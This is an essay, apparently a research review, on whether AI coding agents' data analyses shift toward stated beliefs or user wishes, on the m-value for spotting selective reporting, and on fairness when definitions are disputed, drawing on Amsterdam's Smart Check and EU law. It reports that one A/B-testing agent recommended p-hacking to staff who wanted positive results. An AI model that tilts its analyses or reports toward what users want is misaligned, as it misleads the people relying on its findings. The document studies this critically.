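None of the three studies contradicts the idea that explicitly requesting a favourable result is dangerous. Their results conflict on whether a stated belief is enough to steer the findings. Several differences in their designs could explain this.

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Two Claude 4.5 models, two Qwen3 models | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
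| Beliefs compared | Two opposing views | Hypothesis probably false or true | One view or none |
| Freedom to explore | 100 analyses in ten rounds, with earlier results in view | Free choice of method for a fixed quantity | Written plan first, then analysis |
| Outcome | The one estimate selected | Whether the report supports the hypothesis | Average of all estimates, and the verdict |
| Effect of belief alone | Clear gap | Modest | Little or none |

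The size of the gap probably depends a good deal on the outcome measure. In the invented example, the gap is twice as large in the selected analyses as in the average of the last round. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every analysis in a run, which leaves out the effect of selection. Comparing two opposing beliefs also produces a larger gap than comparing one belief with none, if each belief shifts the results in its own direction.

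Freedom to explore is another likely cause, because it gives a persona more room to influence the result. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents write a plan before running any analysis and told them not to tune the results. Miao and colleagues had their agents make 90 further attempts after seeing the first ten, and keep revising their approach based on what they found. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that Miao and colleagues had laid out seven kinds of choice for the agents to vary.

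The prompts also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues describe their personas as stating only a belief, but the prompts also told agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. Every round began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question." An agent reminded ten times may reasonably infer that its user wants the perspective to show in its work.

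The choice of model seems less likely to be the main reason, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap with Codex and GPT-5.4. Still, Claude Code and Codex responded very differently to the same confirmatory prompt, so the next model may not behave like the last. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so the explanation remains a matter of judgement. The most plausible one is that a belief has the most influence when an agent can see its results, try again and choose what to report.

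One precaution is therefore to choose the analyses before seeing any results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to re-examine 324 papers, and one agent had to finalise the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran them. This prevents an agent from choosing analyses based on their results, although it may still guess which choices will favour one side.

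### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which summarizes a multiverse analysis in a single number showing whether a reported result is typical of the analyses that someone could have run. It is based on other possible analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is based on the same analysis of hypothetical new data.

Let Π be a distribution of acceptable analyses, *A* an analysis drawn from it, and *T*(*A*) the result that *A* gives on the actual data. For a reported result *t*₀,

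*m*(*t*₀; Π) = 2 × min{P(*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀), P(*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀)}.

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares: the share of analyses with results at least as low as the reported one, and the share with results at least as high. A small m-value means the reported result lies near one end of the range.

Suppose a team reports an effect of +3 points, and agents have produced 200 acceptable analyses of the same data. Six of them give +3 or more. The m-value is 2 × 6/200 = 0.06, so the result is unusual but not among the most extreme 5%. Now suppose 120 of the analyses used the stock of immigrants and 80 used the flow. Of the six high results, one used the stock and five used the flow.

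| Analyses that count as acceptable | Number | Results of +3 or more | m-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures | 200 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Flow only | 80 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Stock only | 120 | 1 | 0.017 |

The data and the reported result are the same in every row, but a critic who thinks only stocks are relevant can call the result extreme, while the team can reply that it is fairly ordinary for an analysis of flows. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value depends on the distribution behind it and say that anyone who reports one must also declare that distribution.

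The researchers built their own distribution from 60 runs, 20 with each immigration persona and 20 with no stated belief, at a cost of about $100. Two thirds of the runs came from agents given a strong opinion. Including these runs helps cover analyses a neutral agent might never try, but it probably also widens the range of results, which makes partisan results look more normal than they would beside neutral runs alone.

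The middle 95% of estimates spanned 0.040, while the confidence interval from a single analysis averaged 0.014 wide. A reader who saw only a typical published interval would have seen about a third of the range.

The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these analyses had been typical draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

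A more innocent explanation is that people and agents analyse data differently. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. Alizadeh and colleagues, who used different agents, compared roughly 857,000 pairs of analyses from different groups and found no agent analysis that exactly matched a human one. A human result that is rare among agents can therefore be common among political scientists. Rebuilding the distribution with Codex left 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 level unchanged, but that shows only that two AI agents agree.

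Running more agents would not necessarily solve this. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that additional independent agents mostly rediscovered the same choices. It recommends asking one agent to list the choices directly and another to decide which are defensible. This would cover the options more efficiently, but someone still has to judge which are defensible and how much weight each gets.

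An unusual result isn't necessarily wrong. If only one team noticed an error in the data, its correct answer would have a very low m-value. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) similarly objects that a small m-value shows that a result is atypical, not whether there is good evidence for an effect. It proposes keeping the agent and prompt fixed and varying the data. If the agent often reports *p* < 0.05 on data that contain no effect, its selection of analyses has distorted the p-value. This method avoids having to define every acceptable analysis, but it would not reveal that an honest choice between stock and flow had determined the sign of the result.

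### Are assigned beliefs like an institution's guidance?

Personas let researchers change one thing and observe the effect, but they are an artificial form of guidance. Few institutions tell an AI agent that it is a scientist with strong views on immigration. An agent may treat a persona as a part to play and exaggerate it. It may also have leanings of its own from training. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to separate role-playing from the agent's own leanings, by first measuring each agent's beliefs and then presenting the same data in a frame that fits them, a neutral frame or one that conflicts with them.

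Real guidance is often weaker than a persona in that it may contain no opinion. In its prompt for humanities grants, DOGE only asked whether each project related to DEI. But even a neutral prompt can contain a hint. Alizadeh and colleagues told all their agents, including those with the ordinary prompt, that an earlier study had found no general effect. Most runs with the ordinary prompt then failed to support the hypothesis, as did most of the human teams, who had replicated the earlier study themselves. It is impossible to say how much the hint contributed in either case.

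Real guidance can be stronger in another respect. A manager who needs good news by Friday can reject an answer and ask again, which is closer to the confirmatory prompts than to a statement of belief. Some direct evidence of this comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped a company's staff run such tests. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as dropping the days with unfavourable readings. One user had asked it to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". The user stated no belief and did not ask for anything false, but the request made clear which answer would be welcome. The paper does not give a rate, so it shows that the problem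 occurs in ordinary work but not how common it is.

An institution can also get the result it wants without pressuring the agent. At $1.68 a run, 20 reports from agents with a neutral prompt cost about $34. If the results vary as much as they did for immigration, a manager can read all 20 and publish the most convenient one. Neither the prompt nor the log of the published run would show that the manager chose it from 20.

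## What does fairness require when the definition is disputed?

It is hard to say what an honest institution should do when people disagree in good faith about what its system should look for. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed at least six answers. Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is a good test of these answers because the city tried hard to be fair and the representatives of benefit claimants still objected.

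### Three kinds of disagreement

Sometimes everybody agrees on the aim, but the institution uses a poor proxy for it. The hospital that ranked patients by predicted costs wanted to help sick people, so a better target would solve most of its problem.

In other cases people agree on several aims but not on how much each should count. Suppose surgeons and patients agree that a donated kidney should add many years of life, and that people who have waited a long time should get their turn. One patient would gain 12 years and has waited one. Another would gain eight and has waited six. If a year gained has weight *w* and a year waited has weight 1 − *w*, the first patient comes out ahead when

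12*w* + 1(1 − *w*) > 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* > 5/9. Perfect forecasts of survival would leave people arguing about whether *w* should be above or below 0.56.

People can also dispute the concept itself. Suppose a city wants to give its few subsidised flats to the "most deserving" families. One official thinks this means the families in greatest need. Another thinks a good record of paying rent makes a family more deserving. A third thinks a good rent record mostly shows that a family has had money, and has no bearing on what it deserves. These officials have no agreed list of factors to weight.

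The philosopher W. B. Gallie described such words in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. People praise something when they apply one of these words to it. What they praise has several parts, which people can rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie compared this to an imaginary sport in which no final score decides the champions. Each team has its own style, and its supporters argue that theirs is the best way to play.

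Gallie added two conditions to separate real disputes over a concept from cases where people use one word for two different things. All sides must draw on the same earlier model of excellence, and their competition must have some chance of improving on it. "Deserving" may not meet these conditions, and "DEI" probably doesn't. Both are still contested in the looser sense that competent speakers disagree about how to apply them.

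Disputes over weights can be hard to distinguish from disputes over a concept, because rival accounts of a concept often rank the same parts differently. One way to tell them apart is by how people react to a compromise. In the kidney case, a weight of 0.5 might disappoint both sides, but neither would call it a misunderstanding. By contrast, an official who thinks rent history is irrelevant to what people deserve will consider any formula that includes it mistaken.

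Better measurement settles a disagreement only when it is about a poor proxy. If everyone wants to find sick patients, an auditor can compare the target with another measure of sickness and report the error. When people disagree about how much weight to give two quantities, they can know both exactly and still rank the patients differently. When they dispute the concept, they can't agree on the size of the error, because each side measures it against something else. Measurement can still show that the choice matters less than one might have feared. In the hospital data, a model of illness also found many of the expensive patients, so choosing one aim meant giving up less of the other.

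### Leaving it to the authorities

Someone has to settle the definition, and an elected government has a better claim to do so than a team of programmers. On this view, choosing a target is a policy decision. Elzayn and colleagues treated the tax agency's choice between targeting credits and targeting total underreporting as such a decision.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to welcome software here, which is that its decisions can be easier to examine than a person's. When a manager hires a salesperson, outsiders can only guess what the manager was looking for, and the manager may not know either. In machine learning, a "trainer" algorithm learns from past data and produces a "screener" algorithm that scores new applicants. The trainer cannot run until someone has chosen an outcome for it to optimise, such as sales revenue.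 A court can then ask directly whether that choice was reasonable. It can also change one fact about an applicant and run the screener again, which nobody can do with a manager.

But an explicit target helps only the people who are allowed to see it. ICE had its risk points written down in tables, yet researchers needed a lawsuit to get them. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this and want the law to require institutions to keep the training data and other components of their systems for inspection. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

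Even full disclosure would reveal a disagreement without resolving it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that New York could jail 42% fewer defendants before trial, with no increase in crime, if it used an algorithm to identify the riskiest. Someone who thinks a forecast never justifies jailing a person will still reject the objective. A defender of disclosure can reply that this is an ordinary political argument, and that people will argue better if they can see the objective and the trade-offs. That seems right, but the case for disclosure then depends on people having somewhere to argue before the system goes into use.

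### Reasons that everyone could accept

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks what should happen after an institution has explained itself. Suppose a bank's software refuses a customer a loan, and the customer asks why. The bank could cite the past success of its machine learning methods, the science behind its psychometric test or, in Binns's more fanciful example, divine providence. The customer might reject any of these. Accountability is a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, one person with unusual views can block a careful and accurate system.

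Binns proposes handling such disputes through public reason, an idea from political philosophy. It requires people who exercise power over others to justify their rules by principles that all reasonable members of the society share. These might include equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity, but not the doctrines of one religion. As the philosopher David Estlund put it, even if the pope really had a direct line to God, that would not entitle Catholics to coerce atheists. The definition of a target variable meets this standard if the people who lose out under it could accept the reasons for it.

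Shared principles may be too general to settle which definition to use. Nearly everyone accepts that a city should not pay benefits to people who are not entitled to them and should not harass innocent people. Someone can use these two principles to argue that the city should look for every mistake, or that it should look only for fraud.

Public reason can still rule out some definitions, though it will often leave more than one. Many teams chose their targets because the column was already in their database, but that gives a rejected applicant no reason to accept the result, so it fails the test. The test would also exclude a definition that makes sense only to people with a low opinion of some group.

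### Asking the people affected

Another answer is to have the people affected by the definition help write it. Lee and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff had different views on who should get a delivery. Some cared most about poverty and others about how far the volunteer had to drive. Each participant built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every new donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and organisations earned more points for higher rankings. The system then recommended those with the most points.

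Each participant keeps their own definition of a fair delivery and gets a vote, so participants do not have to agree on one. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the resulting algorithm spread food more fairly than the staff had.

But the participants also had to decide how much each group's votes should count, so part of the dispute shifted to that question. A vote also does not satisfy a minority who think the winning definition is wrong. Every democratic procedure has these problems, and people still accept elections, partly because the losers can try again. This argument for voting works for a food charity, where most participants share the basic aim. It is weaker when the people affected do not want the system at all, because a process for designing a tool may give them no way to say so.

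There is good evidence against letting other people guess what benefit claimants want. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes three surveys in which researchers in Berlin and Toulouse asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain to choose between a human official who might take eight weeks to decide on a benefit and a faster AI system that wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more applicants. Claimants were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants understood non-claimants' views better. Telling people that they could appeal to a human made little difference.

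The survey asked who should make the decision, not what the definition should be. But an institution whose staff design for benefit claimants and have never claimed benefits themselves seems likely to make the same kind of mistake about definitions.

### Acting only on stable cases

An institution could also avoid choosing a definition. It would apply every reasonable one and act only on cases where they all lead to the same decision. The people affected would then know that their outcome didn't depend on which definition was used.

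Suppose a city scores 1,000 applications under two definitions. Each definition flags 100 people, and 30 people are on both lists. The city would investigate those 30. It would leave the 140 people on only one list alone or pass their applications to an official unflagged. Adding a third reasonable definition can reduce the number of people flagged under every definition but cannot increase it, so people who want fewer investigations have an incentive to keep proposing definitions.

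The rule also favors one side when one definition falls within another, as "fraud" falls within "any mistake". If the city acts only on cases that meet both definitions, it in effect adopts the narrower one, and the side that wanted to look only for fraud gets its way without having to persuade anyone.

That outcome is defensible for investigations, because an investigation is a burden, and leaving someone alone is a sensible default when reasonable people disagree about whether they deserve it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to benefits. If a hospital gives care only to patients who qualify under every definition of need, the strictest definition decides who gets it, and patients whose need is disputed go without, although nobody has shown that their need is smaller. A programme with a fixed number of places may also have some left over, which it has to give to somebody.

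### Drawing lots

When several people have a good claim to something that only one can have, it may be fair to draw lots. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome held that a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that she get it, and that her claim does not vanish because someone else's is slightly stronger. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. An algorithm that picks the top score would always choose the first patient, while a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give the second a chance too.

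With claims *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ, person *i* wins the first place with probability *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ). The institution then removes the winner from the draw and repeats it for the next place. Everyone with a claim above zero has some chance, and a stronger claim always gives a better chance.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery can be grossly unfair. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, the second should not be able to win it by luck. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss unemployment records, using predictions of who would be out of work for at least a year. The predictions were only moderately good, and about 63% of the people ranked in the top quarter stayed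 unemployed that long. Giving half of the places by lottery to people around the cut-off lowered that figure by just 0.8%.

Lotteries matter more when many institutions use similar software, because without them the same person can be rejected everywhere. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, lotteries that lowered expected performance by 2% cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

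Jain and colleagues mention doubt about the definition as one reason to randomise, but their experiments randomise over uncertain claims and over models retrained to predict the same target. Extending the idea to rival definitions is not straightforward. In this invented example, three applicants compete for one place.

| Applicant | Need, definition 1 | Need, definition 2 | Chance if a coin picks the definition | Chance if average need sets the weights |
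|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50% | 31% |
| B | 40 | 90 | 50% | 31% |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0% | 38% |

If the institution tosses a coin to pick a definition and then selects the applicant with the highest score, applicant C can never win, despite having a strong claim under either definition. A lottery among the applicants, weighted by their average need across the definitions, gives C the best chance. So it would be better to draw lots among people than among definitions, though averaging again requires someone to set the weights and a common scale.

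Lotteries also presuppose that people accept the rival definitions as reasonable. Someone who prefers a different weight for waiting time might well accept a lottery, but someone who thinks a definition is racist will not accept even a 50% chance that it will be used.

Jain and colleagues recommend lotteries for some decisions, but not for criminal justice. They argue that courts have to establish whether each accusation is true, and that a defendant's claim to a fair hearing does not compete with anyone else's.

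### Refusing to automate

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and make decisions about them based on the prediction. They think many of these systems should not exist. They imagine a state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone whose predicted accident risk is low enough. In this scenario, families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. Accidents are too rare to train on, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. Teenagers who pass take it as proof that they drive safely and start to drive worse.

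The paper makes seven criticisms of real systems. A good prediction may not show which action would help. The outcome a system predicts may not match the concept it is meant to measure, and the training data may not match the people it judges. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Systems perform differently for different groups, people find ways to game them, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues examined eight important systems, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection, and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each.

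They argue that fairness requires people to keep debating values. People can do this while they decide cases, but a model applies one answer to everybody, as if the debate were over.

Wang and colleagues want to reverse the burden of proof, so that a system counts as illegitimate until its developer answers these objections. They do not call for a complete ban. They ask for more justification when a government runs the system, when people have no alternative, when the consequences are severe and when the system imposes burdens instead of providing opportunities.

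An obvious objection is that institutions will make the decisions anyway, and human judgment has many of the same flaws. An official who decides which families are "deserving" is also using a definition, and probably hasn't written it down. Wang and colleagues reply that institutions have other options, such as writing simple rules by hand, holding a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or trying to make the resource less scarce. They also concede that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They therefore disagree with Kleinberg and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups want developers to account for their choices, but they differ on who should prevail when the evidence is poor.

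In a more recent paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) lean towards repair. They also object to treating social problems as prediction problems, but go on to ask how researchers could study a decision system as an intervention that changes people's lives. The 35 authors include all four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, which had already suggested evaluating decisions by their effects, so this isn't a reversal. But such studies also need an agreed outcome. A city that wants to know whether investigations "work" must first decide whether to count euros recovered, debts avoided or people frightened away from applying.

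### What happened in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, by catching mistakes before the city paid out money it would later reclaim. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and left out gender, nationality and postal codes.

They also chose a fairness measure in advance. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted the same share of each group to be wrongly flagged, because it had considered how a needless investigation affects people. In its first test, the model wrongly flagged 17.68% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

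The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. Among the cases labelled "investigation worthy", it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Suppose 100 past cases have the same features, all involve people with a non-Western nationality, and 60 have the label. The model would learn a score of 0.60, which is above the city's threshold of 0.56. If each labelled case has a weight of 0.8 and each of the others has a weight of 1.2, each group adds up to 48. The score then falls to 0.50, and the city no longer flags people with those features.

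Nobody re-examined the 60 labels in this example. Reweighting changes how much each label counts, and whether that is a correction or a preference depends on whether one trusts the labels. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues against assuming that the unadjusted model is neutral, because its data and design already reflect choices. That is a fair defence of the city against the charge of favouritism, but the adjusted model isn't neutral either, because it reflects a choice to protect some groups and not others. The city corrected only for nationality. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in how often flags were wrong.

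In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In the 2023 live pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The pilot was small, so chance may account for some of the change. The model was also barely better than the caseworkers at picking the right applications, so the city could not say that accuracy required some unfairness.

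The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of claimants and their advocates, had withdrawn long before then. City staff first showed it the plan in autumn 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center report, its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but they stopped taking part after six months. In a March 2022 letter, they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group.

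In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Growing political pressure also contributed to the decision, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

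### How the six positions fare

Smart Check involved all three kinds of disagreement. The labels were a doubtful proxy, people differed on how to weigh a missed mistake against a needless investigation, and they disagreed about what makes an application worth investigating, or whether a model should decide that. Reweighting and testing were attempts to fix the proxy. The Participation Council's main complaint was about the other two disagreements, so better test results would probably not have changed its mind.

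Amsterdam's project is strong evidence for Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. The city checked its caseworkers for bias so that it could compare the model with them, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without the project, it might never have checked. But the model's target was less explicit than the theory predicts, because "investigation worthy" meant whatever the investigators had thought it meant. An accountable politician made the final decision, but only late in the project. Elected city councillors learned of the project after years of work, in the month when the city had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the city had never had the political argument about questions such as "What is bias?"

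Public reason did not settle the dispute either, because the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same principle, one that any reasonable person could accept. In the Algorithm Register, the city justified the model by its "proportionality", since better predictions would mean fewer needless investigations. The Participation Council called it "disproportionate" because fraud was so rare. The shared principle did give them something to test, however. The city's argument depended on fewer investigations, but the pilot produced more.

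Participation changed the model's inputs but couldn't change the decision to build it. Open Research Amsterdam, a website on which the city presents its research, lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and calls the Participation Council's input "valuable". That description is odd, because the process ended with the participants asking the city to stop. Their influence also depended on the government they were criticising. The municipal council later withdrew the ordinance on which the Participation Council was based, following a proposal dated 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The proposal came about two weeks after the pilot ended, but the timing does not prove a connection.

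The city did not try acting only on stable cases, though it could have done so with little work. Several employees could have labelled the same past applications, some looking for any meaningful mistake and others only for signs of concealment. If they had agreed on many cases, the city could have started with those. Agreement on only a few would have shown the city in 2019 that it had no settled target.

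A lottery would have spread the burden of investigation so that no group could say it was targeted. Until 2007, Amsterdam went further and visited every applicant at home, which treated people equally but intruded heavily on their privacy and took a lot of staff time. Checking a small random sample would also have given the city training data that resembled its ordinary applicants, but most of the people checked would have done nothing wrong. The argument of Jain and colleagues does not fully apply here, because people have a claim to be left alone, not to be investigated. Choosing people by lottery respects that claim only if the city really does need to check someone.

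Smart Check falls outside the definition used by Wang and colleagues because it learned from past human judgments. They exclude such models without saying that they are legitimate, but their questions still apply here. The city was imposing a burden on people who had nowhere else to apply, which is the kind of burden they think needs the most justification. Hans de Zwart, the city's informal adviser, reached the conclusion that Wang and colleagues would have, and thought that no amount of technical work could rescue the project.

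Stopping Smart Check did not remove the bias, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who had biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back to them was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a model applies the same error to every applicant, while caseworkers vary, but that difference does not help the women whom the caseworkers wrongly flagged.

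### Which positions fit together

Most of the six positions answer different questions, so an institution can adopt several of them. Wang and colleagues' burden of proof can come first, because it concerns whether to build a system at all. The institution can then use public reason to rule out definitions that have no justification beyond convenience or prejudice. The people affected can add definitions that the staff have overlooked and argue against the ones that remain. Finally, an authority that voters can remove adopts a short list of definitions and publishes it with its reasons.

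The last two steps can handle any remaining disagreement. Jain and colleagues combine them for retrained models. They trained 11 versions of each model, gave a place to everyone whom all 11 selected, and filled the remaining places by a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected each person. With one type of model, this put about a third of the places into the lottery and lowered performance by only 0.2%. An institution could do the same with definitions in place of versions. It would probably lose more performance on any single target, because different targets tend to produce more varied lists than different models of one target. For burdens such as investigations, it could act only on cases selected under every definition, plus a small random sample of the rest to check what it was missing.

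Some of the positions conflict in their stronger forms. If the authority always has the last word, the people affected can advise but never refuse, which is roughly what happened in Amsterdam. If they have a veto, they can stop an elected government from carrying out a policy that most voters support. The higher the stakes for the people affected, the stronger the case for letting them at least delay a project until elected representatives have debated it. Participation can also conflict with public reason when participants vote for a definition on grounds that outsiders could reasonably reject. If an institution refuses to automate at all, most of the other positions become irrelevant unless it applies them to its staff.

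The combination works best when people disagree about weights, because they can see that the other side has a point and can accept a lottery or a narrow list of stable cases without giving up much in principle. It works less well for a contested concept, where one side may think the other's definition should not be an option at all. The institution can still say openly whose definition it has adopted, keep the consequences small and reversible, and set a date to debate the definition again.

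The same questions apply without machine learning, because Amsterdam's caseworkers also decide which applications look suspicious. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

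## What do law and audit practice ask of whoever sets the definition?

Discrimination law mostly deals with what a system does to people. A woman rejected by a hiring model can object that it selects too few women, but she usually cannot sue just because the employer defined a "good" employee poorly. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also covers the definition itself by requiring developers to write down and explain some of their framing choices, but those requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

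### The definition on file in Europe

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, essential public services, policing and migration. A welfare model such as Smart Check would almost certainly count as high-risk, but a prompt for sorting museum grants probably wouldn't, because arts funding is not on the list.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and either supplies it to others or uses it itself. An organisation that uses a system is a deployer. Amsterdam would have been both, while a shop that buys hiring software is only a deployer.

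The data rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page require providers to address "the relevant design choices" and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under these rules, the company behind the hospital tool that predicted costs would have had to state its assumption that spending measures health needs. An auditor could then have tested that assumption.

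Providers must also use data that are relevant to the system's purpose, look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. A provider could therefore break the law by choosing a very poor proxy, even if it documented the choice. No regulator has enforced the rule yet, so it is unclear how poor the proxy would have to be.

The provider must also keep technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this covers what the system is "designed to optimise for", the key design choices and the reasons for them, why the performance measures are appropriate, and relevant changes the provider makes over the system's life. The list does not mention rejected alternatives. A provider that had considered predicting costs, avoidable costs and illness could choose costs, give a reason, and leave out how many Black patients the other two would have selected.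 The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess the system, so the people the system scores have no general right to read it.

Most of these requirements may not apply to simple tools. If a high-risk system involves no training, the data rules cover only its test data. A table of points written by officials, like the one ICE used, may not count as an AI system. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and a tool that only adds up points arguably doesn't.

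The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and tell people that they are subject to it. Deployers who control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative. The article does not require deployers to give reasons for the threshold they set.

The duties for systems in the listed areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that businesses needed more time because many of the technical standards and guidelines were unfinished. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for areas such as hiring and welfare, and 2 August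 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, so a city with an older model may have until then.

### Does a new threshold make a new system?

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, or if it gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*). A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the system's original assessment and either changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the high-risk rules.

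Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer whose HR department changes the weights for ranking job applicants and lowers the score needed for the shortlist. The department uses the vendor's settings menu, without touching the data or the code. The new settings may change the system's risks, but it is unclear whether they amount to a substantial modification. In June 2026 the European Commission was still working on guidelines for such cases.

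The answer may depend on how the vendor wrote the original assessment. If the assessment covered every cut-off from 0.3 to 0.8, a retailer that moves from 0.7 to 0.4 has made a change the vendor foresaw. Schnurr describes the scope of the assessment as a strategic choice for providers. A broad scope saves everyone work and is reasonable if the vendor tested the whole range. If the vendor tested only a few settings, nobody may have checked the setting the retailer uses.

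Writing a prompt can also make someone a provider. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot and a prompt template to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the same applies when HR staff ask the company's ordinary chatbot to compare a few candidates. Schnurr warns that a strict reading would turn many ordinary users into providers. But a lenient reading would let staff use an undocumented prompt to help decide who gets an interview.

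### Unequal results

European discrimination law applies whether or not the AI Act does. An employer discriminates indirectly if an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. The choice of target can create such a criterion. Weerts and colleagues note that past salary can be one when employers use it to set pay. EU lawmakers went further here and barred employers from asking applicants about their pay history, a rare example of a law that rules out a particular proxy.

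American law has a similar doctrine called disparate impact, which covers employment, lending and housing. The plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a selection process disadvantages a protected group. The defendant can then show that the process serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which would meet that need equally well with a smaller disparity.

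The definition matters at the second step of a disparate impact case, when the employer has to show that its selection method is related to the job. This is difficult if the target has little to do with the work. Federal guidelines from 1978 also told employers to check that their measures of job performance did not unfairly alter any group's scores. But a court reaches this step only if the plaintiff has already shown a disparity. If an employer's definition is arbitrary but affects every group equally, nobody has a disparate impact claim.

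### Is a different target a less discriminatory alternative?

A model with a different target can count as a less discriminatory alternative, but this is harder to prove than for a model with the same target. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) defines such an algorithm as one that performs as well as the original and has a meaningfully smaller gap in selection rates. It includes problem formulation among the stages at which developers can look for one. However, it measures performance by whatever suitable metric the model is trained to optimise, and two models with different targets have no such metric in common. Laufer and colleagues assume a fixed target for clarity, but note that a plaintiff in a real lawsuit could argue that the target is flawed.

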